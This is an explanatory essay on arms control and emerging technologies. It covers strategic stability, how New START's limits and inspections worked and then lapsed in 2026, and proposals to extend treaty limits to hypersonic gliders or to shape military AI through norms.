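# Arms control and emerging technologies: extending existing treaties or shaping how the technologies develop

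## How the question arose and what its terms mean

Arms control is the practice by which states, often hostile to one another, restrict the weapons they develop, hold or use. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. Under the most thorough of these, inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles, bombers and warheads. Several of the treaties have now lapsed or collapsed. Meanwhile, armed forces are adopting technologies poorly suited to the old method: artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations, weapons against satellites, and missiles that manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

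In 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, wrote in *Revitalizing Arms Control* that the question is how governments can "shape the trajectory of states' development and use" of the new technologies, so that the international system becomes more predictable and stable. She rejected the alternative question of whether governments can expand an "already strained" architecture to cover these technologies. That architecture consists of the arms control treaties, the export control groups and the standing forums where states discuss weapons.

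Jenkins had reason to call it strained. Russia had just suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and China was building warheads at a rate that would give it about 1,500 by 2035. The strain has since grown. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but not negotiations on limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

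So anyone who wants to extend US-Russian nuclear limits to new weapons must first negotiate a treaty that can include them. "Extending" can therefore mean bringing a technology under an existing treaty or forum or, more broadly, negotiating a new treaty that uses the same method of binding limits with checks. "Shaping" relies mainly on norms, transparency, technical standards and political commitments (public promises that create no legal obligation).

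### Arms control as a tool between adversaries

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, quotes it in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that enemies are rarely opposed on everything. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to make the competition in weapons less costly and risky, and to keep a war limited if one comes. They defined arms control as military cooperation in pursuit of these shared interests. They called it an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", which makes it part of defence planning and does not require the parties to be friends.

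Arms control need not involve disarmament either. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay that *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005, that schemes to prevent surprise attack are fully compatible with a national military policy. Henry Kissinger, writing in the same period, thought that both sides should try to develop retaliatory forces the other could not destroy, which would mean that building a new submarine can serve arms control better than scrapping a missile.

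Others in those years defined arms control differently. Robert Bowie included any agreement among several powers that regulates some part of their military capability. Donald Brennan included cooperation over how states develop and use forces as well as how many they have, but required that the measures remove more danger than they introduce. That requirement is hard to meet with new technologies, because a state that opens its software to a rival's inspectors may show them how to defeat it.

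Jenkins takes the broad view, counting codes of conduct, joint statements, crisis hotlines and exchanges of information as well as treaties. Péczeli (2024) does too in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, and adds that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their own advantages. In this sense, arms control covers any agreed or reciprocal restraint between states on developing, holding or using weapons, whether legally binding or not. Extending existing treaties and shaping how technologies develop are then both forms of arms control, and people who favour one or the other disagree about which tools to use.

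### Strategic stability

Much of nuclear arms control aims at strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons.

Crisis stability concerns the decision to fire. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the idea to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two nuclear powers are close to war and each could destroy much of the other's arsenal by shooting first. Each has a reason to shoot even if it does not want a war, because it fears the other is about to shoot. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way, which makes waiting look even more dangerous. Most of the pressure to shoot first would disappear if both arsenals could survive a first strike.

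Arms-race stability concerns the decision to build weapons. A state that thinks its forces are vulnerable will add to them or replace them with weapons that are harder to hit, and its rival may read the build-up as preparation for an attack. Acton treats the two parts as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state might fire within minutes or hours. It can put its forces on alert within hours or days, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister, Lin Biao, feared a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move weapons it already has within months, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, apparently in part because he had learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. Building new weapons takes years.

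Governments use the term "strategic stability" loosely. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined it as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Trenin, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, 2019). Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START talks, found that people also used it to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even peaceful relations in general. Acton notes that Russian officials have stretched it to include imbalances in conventional forces, and that much Chinese writing doubts whether it applies between powers as unequal as China and the United States then were. Two delegations can therefore easily sign a commitment to preserve strategic stability and mean different things by it.

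An older complaint is that the concept treats weapons as the cause of wars that politics causes. Acton mostly concedes the point about causes. The more modest defence is that if relations break down for any reason, it is better that nobody feels pushed to use nuclear weapons out of fear. Francis Gavin's essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds tensions in Schelling's own work and in the use of the concept to describe American nuclear policy. Still, the narrow sense is useful in practice because it lets one ask a definite question about a new technology, which is whether it makes a nuclear power more afraid of losing its forces or the ability to command them.

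Several emerging technologies may give states new ways to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. Early in the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could plausibly destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch. The introduction to a 2026 roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes other means. AI could search sensor data for mobile missiles that conventional weapons could then hit. Cyber operations could, at least in principle, disrupt nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attack and orders nuclear use. The introduction also notes that better sensors and analysis could calm a crisis by giving leaders more time and clearer information, and that the use of new technologies in the war in Ukraine has not so far led to nuclear escalation. The danger is plausible, but the case for it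 rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experience.

### The existing architecture

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It can involve inspectors on the ground or national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors.

An agreement can be legally binding without providing for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). The export control groups have neither legal force nor verification. Schoernig and Sauer's *Emerging Disruptive Technologies* describes one of them, the Missile Technology Control Regime, as a voluntary political understanding. Procedure also matters. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons takes decisions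 by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

| Agreement | What it limits | Binding? | Verification | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised nuclear powers | Yes | International inspections of nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons | In force; the 2026 review conference ended without consensus, Perry World House reports |
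| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Yes | On-site inspections, data exchanges, national technical means | Expired in February 2026; no talks on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes | On-site inspections, national technical means | Ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew alleging Russian violations |
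| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Yes | International inspections | In force; destruction of declared stockpiles complete since July 2023, as Jenkins notes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Yes | None | In force; 189 parties |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980) | Particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons | Yes | No inspection body | In force; 128 parties, who in November extended talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 |
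| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Yes | No inspections in orbit | In force |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1970s) | Exports of nuclear material, equipment and technology | No | None; members license their own exports | Operating |
| Australia Group (1985) | Exports useful for making chemical or biological weapons | No | None; members license their own exports | Operating |
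| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Exports of missiles, large drones and their technology | No | None; members license their own exports | Operating, with 35 members; looser US reading of the drone rules since 2020 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods | No | None; members license their own exports | Operating, with 42 members |

Both treaties that sent American and Russian inspectors to each other's missile bases have ended. Broad prohibitions and some groups of exporting countries remain, but only two of the prohibitions have international inspectorates. None of the treaties mentions AI or cyber operations. This complicates the case for extending existing treaties, because the agreements with the most developed methods for counting missiles no longer exist.

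### Which technologies count as emerging

There is no agreed list of emerging technologies. Schoernig and Sauer write that counts usually range from six to fourteen, and their examples run from robotics to nanotechnology and "human enhancement". Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, listed six: hypersonic weapons, offensive cyber operations, means of disrupting or destroying satellites, military uses of AI, drones, and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Bugos chose capabilities that armed forces already had or would have within about ten years, and that governments had begun to discuss. Péczeli includes only technologies that could destabilise the nuclear domain, which adds quantum technologies, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and modern missile defences.

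AI, hypersonic missiles and space systems appear on all three lists. Drones are less clearly emerging. Schoernig and Sauer estimate that more than 100 countries have developed or bought military drones, and think it "a bit of a stretch" to still call drones emerging.

Some of the others are not very new either. Bugos notes that China's work on anti-satellite missiles and some applications of AI have roots in the 1960s. Russia fired hypersonic Kinzhal missiles in Ukraine in March 2022, while quantum computing is still at an early stage of research. A workable definition has to cover technologies at such different stages, so emerging technologies are those that are still maturing and could change military power.

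Officials often say "emerging and disruptive technologies". Schoernig and Sauer trace "disruptive" to the economist Clayton Christensen, who used it for innovations that let a small firm displace established ones. Applied to states, it implies that weaker powers could leapfrog stronger ones, a prediction that can turn out wrong. Two months after Russia's first Kinzhal missile strikes, General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said that the few missiles used had produced no "game-changing effects" beyond their speed.

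### Weapons that inspectors can count and technologies that they cannot

A hypersonic weapon travels at five times the speed of sound or more. One type, the boost-glide vehicle, rides a rocket upwards and then glides a long way through the atmosphere. The other is a cruise missile with an air-breathing engine. Both fly lower than a ballistic missile and can change course, which makes it hard to tell where they are heading. Arms control negotiators can still treat them as missiles, because the parties can define them by range and launch method, agree on a maximum number, declare where they keep theirs and let inspectors check the declarations on site. Péczeli therefore puts hypersonic weapons among the few emerging technologies for which negotiators could still agree on numerical limits. New START's rules already applied to gliders carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles, such as Russia's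 Avangard. One complication is whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but a treaty can get round this by counting every missile of a given type, whatever its payload.

AI offers no such object. Jenkins calls it a "general-purpose enabling technology", one that improves many other things and has no clear line between civilian and military versions. It is the extreme case of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Copying a trained model takes little effort, so a limit of ten models would be meaningless. The same model might schedule a navy's spare parts or help choose its targets, and a missile with AI guidance can look identical from the outside to one without it. Much of the research also happens in companies and open research communities, so a military application may lack what Jenkins calls the "fingerprints" that inspectors look for. Péczeli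 likewise concludes that many enabling technologies cannot be counted, that on-site inspection does not apply to them, and that satellites are practically useless for monitoring them.

Perry World House adds that the military effects of AI depend more on how an organisation builds it into training, doctrine and routine than on what any one model can do, so a rival would learn rather little from even a perfect inventory. Restraint on AI therefore tends to concern conduct, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Conduct inside a command post is much harder to observe than a missile in a silo.

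The division is less tidy for other technologies. Ground-launched anti-satellite missiles can be counted, but a satellite that can approach another one may be there to repair it or to ram it. Cyber tools are code and share most of AI's difficulties. AI also depends on hardware. Developers train the largest models on many specialised chips in data centres, and proposals for verifying limits on AI usually start with that hardware.

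Governments and analysts have drawn three conclusions from this. Those who want to extend existing treaties argue that binding, verified limits still work for things that can be counted, and that governments should negotiate them for weapons such as hypersonic missiles. Those who want to shape how technologies develop, including Jenkins, would keep treaties for nuclear weapons but have governments influence how states develop and use technologies like AI through norms, transparency and political commitments. Sceptics of both approaches, as Péczeli summarises them, believe that the era of arms control is over because adversaries will not keep their word and the world is too competitive for restraint.

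## What verified, binding treaties do for nuclear risk

Those who want to extend treaties to new technologies and those who would rather shape the technologies by other means agree that binding treaties with inspections have worked well for nuclear weapons. Even the American officials who let the last such treaty lapse mostly accept this. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, published the day after New START expired, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that past agreements with Moscow "left the United States safer".

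The simplest case is the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. A total ban is fairly easy to check, because a single forbidden missile proves a violation. New START was harder to verify, because each side kept hundreds of missiles and the other needed to know how many warheads they carried.

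### What New START limited

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to get below three ceilings:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

A missile counts as deployed when it sits in a working launcher, such as a silo or a submarine's launch tube. The ceiling of 800 was added late in the negotiations. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, it was meant to prevent "break out". Without it, a country could have kept a large stock of empty launchers and spare bombers and then loaded them quickly. Within the ceilings, each side could choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

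The warhead count was based on reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere. Under the original START treaty of 1991, every missile counted as carrying the fixed number of warheads negotiators had assigned to its type, even if it carried fewer. New START instead used the number of reentry vehicles actually on each missile, including those with conventional warheads.

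Bombers had a different rule, under which each one counted as a single warhead even though it could carry many weapons. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a count of the weapons on board would usually have been zero. The negotiators settled on one as a compromise. They also thought bombers should count for less because they fly slowly, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. Each side could therefore deliver more than 1,550 weapons without breaking the treaty.

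### How each side checked the other

The two governments kept a shared database of their forces. Twice a year, each declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier so that the other side could track it from base to base. Between updates, the governments notified each other of changes through dedicated centres in Washington and Moscow. If one removed a missile from its silo for maintenance, it had to tell the other within five days. Each also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other had time to aim a satellite at the exit.

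The treaty also barred each side from destroying, blinding or jamming the other's national technical means, including its satellites, and from hiding weapons in ways that would stop those satellites from checking compliance. Ordinary shelters and covers at missile bases remained legal, because banning them would have disrupted normal operations.

New START also allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, covered working bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, covered places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, or confirmed that the other side had destroyed or converted weapons as declared. The original START treaty had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one Type One inspection accomplished as much as two of the old ones. Each country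 used its full quota in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

By 1 February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to the State Department. The number of inspections had not changed for almost three years because the parties agreed to halt them in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, but they kept exchanging notifications. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported the same 328 inspections but only 19,852 notifications.

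The methods are much stronger together. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the warheads inside, and a declaration is only a claim. An inspector can count warheads, but only on the missile being inspected. To hide a missile from all three, a government would have to leave it out of the database, move it without satellites detecting it, and keep it away from bases whenever inspectors arrived.

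### An inspection of a missile base

Suppose American inspectors want to visit a Russian base with missiles in silos. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the procedure in great detail.

The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, without saying which base it will visit. Up to ten inspectors fly to one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examine their equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base in writing. From no more than an hour later, the base's staff may not remove missiles, open silo doors or start work on any warheads. The escorts also say how many of the base's deployed missiles are there. If fewer than half are there, the team can pick another base or go home without using up one of its inspections.

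The Russians have 24 hours to get the team to the base, where they hand over a written statement of how many reentry vehicles are on each deployed missile. The team leader then chooses one missile for a warhead count, along with one silo that the Russians have declared empty. The order is important because Russia has to commit to a number for every missile before it knows which one the Americans will open.

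At the silo, inspectors check its coordinates with a satellite receiver and watch the door open from 50 metres away or less. From then on, they may keep the top of the silo in sight and look into any vehicle that approaches, in case it is carrying warheads in or out. The Russians can usually choose how to display the warheads. If they remove the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, each inspector in a small group gets up to three minutes to look down the silo and confirm that nothing has been left behind.

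A vehicle then carries the front section to an enclosed room, with inspectors watching it all the way. The inspectors search the room beforehand and guard or seal the exits. The Russians take off the missile's nose covering in private and put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle, which hides its design but must leave the vehicles countable. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to count them from no more than five metres away.

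Missiles can also carry decoys or ballast, which do not count as warheads. If the Russians say an object is one of these, they have to show that it is not nuclear, and may use a neutron detector to do so. The team first measures background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile. It then takes two readings close to the object and compares their average with a threshold based on the background. After the count, inspectors search the room again to make sure no reentry vehicle is outside the front section. Both sides record the results in a report.

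All this effort produces an exact count for one missile. How much does that tell the United States about the rest? Say that Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and that inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random. The chance of missing all the altered ones would be 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So the inspectors would have a 65% chance of catching Russia in the first year and an 88% chance within two. If Russia had altered half its missiles, they would almost certainly find out in the first year. (Real inspections were a bit less powerful than this, since some visits went to bomber bases and no team could choose a missile that was away at sea.)

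A government could therefore cheat a little for a while without being caught, but it would not gain much. Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, so one extra warhead on every tenth missile would have added at most about 50. The prospect of being caught also matters. Edward Warner, the defence secretary's representative at the talks, told senators that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported.

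### How this lowers nuclear risk

Verified limits mainly reduce the pressure to plan for the worst. If a rival has 300 missiles that can each carry four warheads but actually carry two, a military planner who can check will prepare for 600 warheads. A planner who cannot check may feel obliged to prepare for 1,200, and will ask for more weapons to match. The rival sees those weapons arriving and loads its own missiles fully, which makes the mistaken estimate true. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits A New Era After the End of New START* likewise treats predictability as the main benefit of arms control at its best.

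Limits also give early warning. Under New START, the factory notices helped each side track how fast the other was producing missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Changes in the status of missiles and submarines showed when warheads were going into or out of service. A country that wanted to build up its forces had to declare it, lie about it despite a system designed to detect false declarations, or leave the treaty, which required three months' notice. Any of these would give the other side time to respond before the balance had changed much.

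Either side could take suspicious activity to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of American and Russian officials that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Much of its work was routine. In February 2012, for example, the commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) settled how many of the previous year's missile launches the parties would share flight data on. But the commission could also adjust the inspection rules without a formal amendment to the treaty, and either side could use it to ask whether a new weapon fell under the limits. It had no power to order a halt, so a country could go on deploying a disputed weapon while the talks continued.

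Péczeli argues that without a legal framework, states would find it harder to share sensitive information or admit inspectors, and easier to abandon their promises. New START supports the point about access. It gave inspectors legal immunity, forbade them to publish what they learned without the consent of both governments, and specified who could stand where and for how long. It is hard to imagine the Russian or American armed forces opening a nuclear missile to foreigners on the basis of a non-binding joint statement.

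The stronger doubt is whether the treaty changed the number of weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) records critics' view that Russia would probably have cut its forces anyway. Russia's figures from March 2022 partly support them. Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the ceiling of 700, so that limit can hardly have held it back, and the critics were probably right about missiles. But Russia also had 1,474 warheads against a ceiling of 1,550, and its missiles had room for more, so the warhead ceiling seems to have been a real constraint. The treaty also gave the United States a more detailed view of what Russia had than anything else would have.

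### When the inspections stopped

Inspections never resumed after the pandemic. Russia refused to allow them in 2022, and in January 2023 the United States declared this a violation. Russia suspended its participation the following month. It stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February and turned down an American request for an emergency meeting of the commission. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid, but its only practical remedy was to stop cooperating in turn. It then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications.

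Russia said that it would still respect the three ceilings, which created something close to a natural experiment in keeping the limits without the checks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead ceiling for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The United States could no longer certify that Russia was complying.

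So the immediate effect was to make U.S. estimates of Russia's arsenal less precise. No American had inspected a Russian base for more than four years, but satellites and other intelligence were enough to rule out a large build-up, though not to settle whether Russia had 1,540 warheads or 1,570. The U.S. State Department did not regard this uncertainty as a threat to national security, and it acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all of it. Still, the estimates started from the last declared figures, and they became less reliable each year those figures were not updated.

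### When the ceilings lapsed

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties used it in 2021, so the treaty could not be extended past 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to its ceilings for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had still not formally replied when the treaty expired. American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. In December the Arms Control Association described Trump as having turned the offer down.

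The United States says New START was not extended because it covered too little. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, acknowledged that data exchanges and inspections had been useful. But he objected that the treaty limited almost all deployed American nuclear weapons and only a fraction of Russia's, because it left out thousands of shorter-range ones. It also left out China, whose stockpile Rubio puts at more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed Washington's readiness to use its capacity to expand its arsenal.

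The American objection has merit, but it concerns which countries and weapons the treaty covered, not whether counting and inspection worked where the parties used them. It also does not rule out keeping the ceilings for a year while the United States looked for something better. The best argument against keeping them is that a year of restraint would have delayed an American response to China. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three major nuclear powers at all. If it cannot, a replacement would be much harder to negotiate than New START was.

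It is hard to establish what each side has done with its forces since February, partly because they no longer exchange figures. Their stated intentions are clearer. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the old ceilings only as long as the United States did. DiNanno said that the United States would finish modernising its forces and could expand them, including with warheads now in storage, if the president decided to. The Council on Foreign Relations thought that both countries seemed ready to deploy more.

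Both countries could do so without building new missiles, because many of their existing missiles have room for extra warheads and both have warheads in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2020 that the United States has more launchers to load, so it would not be at a disadvantage. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, worries more about speed. Liang reports that she warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started a race to add warheads.

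Losing both the inspections and the ceilings does the most harm in such a race. Satellites are good at spotting new silos and submarines, but poor at showing that a missile now carries four warheads instead of two. Inspectors on the ground could have found out until inspections stopped in March 2020. Until February 2026, going over 1,550 deployed warheads would have broken New START, but now it would be legal as well as hard to detect. Lavrov's promise has the same weakness, since it depends on American warhead numbers that Russia can no longer verify. The treaty's ban on blinding or jamming the other side's satellites has also lapsed, just when each side has to rely on them more.

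### What made nuclear missiles verifiable

New START worked as well as it did partly because its negotiators were skilled and partly because the weapons it limited are easy to count. Long-range missiles, submarines and bombers are large, few, distinctive, slow to produce and owned by governments. Inspectors can also count their warheads without learning how the warheads work. We can ask whether any other technology shares each of these properties.

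| Property | How it helped under New START | What to ask about another technology |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Satellites could find silos, submarines and bombers, and a base could not easily hide a missile once inspectors had named it | Can satellites or visiting inspectors see it? |
| Few | Each missile and bomber could have its own identifier, and ten inspections a year made a useful sample | Could a government list every one? |
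| Distinctive | Inspectors could recognise a missile from its measurements, and there was little risk of confusing it with a civilian object | Can an inspector tell it apart from things that remain legal? |
| State-owned | The government that signed the treaty could open every silo and answer for what was inside | Does the government control every place where it might be? |
| Slow to produce | Factory notices and satellite images gave warning before a build-up could change the balance | Would the other side notice a build-up in time to respond? |
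| Countable without exposing secrets | Covers hid the design of the reentry vehicles but left their number visible | Can an inspector confirm what matters without learning how to copy or defeat it? |

Nuclear warheads do badly on this test because they are small and a government can store them almost anywhere. The negotiators got round this by counting the warheads on deployed missiles and limiting the launchers that a country would need to use more. This approach may help with other technologies that are hard to count, if they depend on something larger that is easier to find. But under New START it left warheads in storage unlimited, and each side could now load those onto its missiles.

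## The case for extending existing treaties to new technologies

If a treaty limits ballistic missiles but not gliders, a country that wants more warheads can put them on gliders. People who want to extend treaties worry most about gaps like this. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, argue that a successor to New START would have to count intercontinental gliders and nuclear-powered torpedoes, because the United States or Russia could otherwise use them to get around the new treaty's limits. They also think inspections save money, since monitoring Russia with similar confidence without them would take far more intelligence work.

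A practical argument for extending an existing treaty is that negotiators already have definitions, inspection procedures and a commission to settle disputes. Vaddi and Acton thought that a treaty covering the new Russian weapons would need only minor changes to New START's system of checks, although they expected the talks to take at least a year.

### Three ways to extend a treaty

"Extending" can mean three different things:

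- Governments can change what an existing agreement covers, by amending it, agreeing on a new interpretation, adding a protocol or updating a list of controlled goods.
- They can use an existing forum for talks on a technology that no agreement covers yet.
- They can write a new treaty that borrows the method of an old one, with binding limits and ways to check them.

Amending a treaty is usually the hardest way to change what it covers. In the United States, a substantive amendment needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. New START's commission could adjust inspection rules without ratification, but it could not change what the United States and Russia had agreed to limit.

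Article V of New START allowed either side to raise new weapons in the treaty's commission. Vaddi (2019) thought the treaty gave the United States a framework for limiting the most worrying Russian systems. But a year later, Vaddi and Acton expected little from Article V itself. The two governments would have had to agree that the treaty covered a weapon and then how to count it, and they would almost certainly have failed.

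This weakness goes back to the original 1991 START treaty, which had a similar clause. Brooks, the treaty's chief American negotiator, explains in *The End of Arms Control?* (2020) that the United States expected to be the one inventing new weapons and wanted to exempt its non-nuclear ones from the limits.

Governments can sometimes extend a treaty to new technologies without amending it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare are lawful. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) suggest that states could agree to treat AI tools that advise commanders as "means or methods of warfare", so that the tools would need a legal review. This would be quick, but each state would review its own tools, and the United States is not a party to the protocol.

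Adding a protocol or an item to a control list is easier. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and each country chooses which to join. To add a protocol, the parties must agree by consensus to give a group of experts a mandate to negotiate, adopt a text by consensus, and then ratify it at home. Export control groups can move faster because their members don't have to ratify a treaty. Once members agree to add an item to a list, each government writes it into its own export rules.

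Using an existing forum for new talks takes even less legal work. Péczeli suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers, which already meet as a group, could set up a working group on emerging technologies. She argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliges them to have this discussion. Article VI commits them to work towards disarmament, so they should discuss any new technologies they believe are making that harder. These talks could still go on for years without producing an agreement.

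Governments must negotiate, sign and ratify a new treaty from the beginning, and this is now the main route for controlling American and Russian missiles. A new agreement does not always require a Senate vote, because governments can also make legally binding executive agreements. Brooks notes that Russian law requires a formal agreement before foreign inspectors can visit, but that an executive agreement would be enough.

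### What binding agreements offer

Péczeli, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that governments can adapt the tools they built for nuclear weapons to new technologies. She wants guardrails around the most dangerous uses, with a different tool for each problem, but does not want to stop countries from developing the technologies or bringing them into their armed forces. For each problem, the main choice is between a formal, legally binding agreement and an informal one.

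| | Formal agreements | Informal agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching agreement | Slow bargaining | Faster |
| Approval at home | Often needs ratification, which domestic politics can block | No ratification |
| Checking | Can include inspections and exchanges of sensitive data | Usually none, which is cheaper but makes cheating harder to detect |
| Responding to a violation | Dispute procedures and legal remedies | Few legal remedies, and harder to rally allies |
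| When circumstances change | Hard to adapt | Easy to adapt, but also easy to abandon |

Formal agreements can let a government accuse a rival of cheating without revealing intelligence. When Russia refused inspections in 2022, the United States could declare a violation because the refusal itself broke the treaty. A government that suspects a rival of breaking an informal promise may have only secret intelligence as evidence, and then has to choose between exposing its methods and keeping quiet.

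Péczeli still thinks informal tools suit most emerging technologies, including AI and cyber operations. For example, nuclear powers could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command and control. They could also agree to keep their satellites a minimum distance from each other's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of missile attacks. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, have proposed 700 kilometres. Péczeli thinks formal agreements are possible on hypersonic weapons and missile defence.

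Péczeli's historical model is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where rival powers limited their battleships despite poor relations. Tight budgets had already restricted shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan, so the treaty partly formalized what they were going to do anyway. She concludes that it is easiest today to limit what states have already decided not to do. The United States, for instance, has committed not to pursue nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons. But she also treats the conference as a warning, because competition moved to smaller ships. The United States and Britain also did not build up to their limits, which left them weaker when Japan began to compete harder in the 1930s.

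### Counting hypersonic missiles

Péczeli worries that hypersonic weapons fly unpredictable paths and leave leaders little time to decide. She suggests that a successor to New START could count ground-launched gliders of intercontinental range, whatever they carry, or that a separate treaty could cap the number of gliders in each arsenal.

Vaddi and Acton worked out how such a treaty might count gliders. New START covered missiles that follow a ballistic path for most of their flight, which gliders do not. Russia's Avangard glider counted only because the treaty covered the missile that carried it, so a future glider on a new rocket might not have counted. If Russia had replaced 20 ballistic missiles with 20 uncounted gliders, its official total would have fallen by 20, and it could have deployed 20 more ballistic missiles without breaking the treaty.

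The proposed solution is to define gliders separately, as land-based weapons that use aerodynamic lift to sustain unpowered flight over most of their path and have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The gliders, their launchers and their warheads would then count towards the same three ceilings as ballistic missiles. Inspectors would use much the same procedures as they did for ballistic missiles.

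A country could try to escape the limit by claiming that its glider flies only 5,000 kilometres. Vaddi and Acton would therefore calculate range using the highest speed the glider had reached in any flight test. Existing early-warning satellites can probably track a glider for almost its whole flight, so the other side could measure the glider's speed and its ratio of lift to drag, and estimate the range for itself.

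They also wanted to fix the weakness in Article V. Under their version, any new kind of weapon with strategic range would count automatically unless the parties had exempted it in advance. The country deploying the weapon would have to report each unit when it left the factory. The commission would negotiate only the details, such as how to inspect the weapon, and its decisions would be binding without another ratification. Each side would also declare every year which new weapons it was developing and when it expected to deploy them. At least for weapons visible to satellites, this is a good answer to the complaint that treaties cannot keep up with technology.

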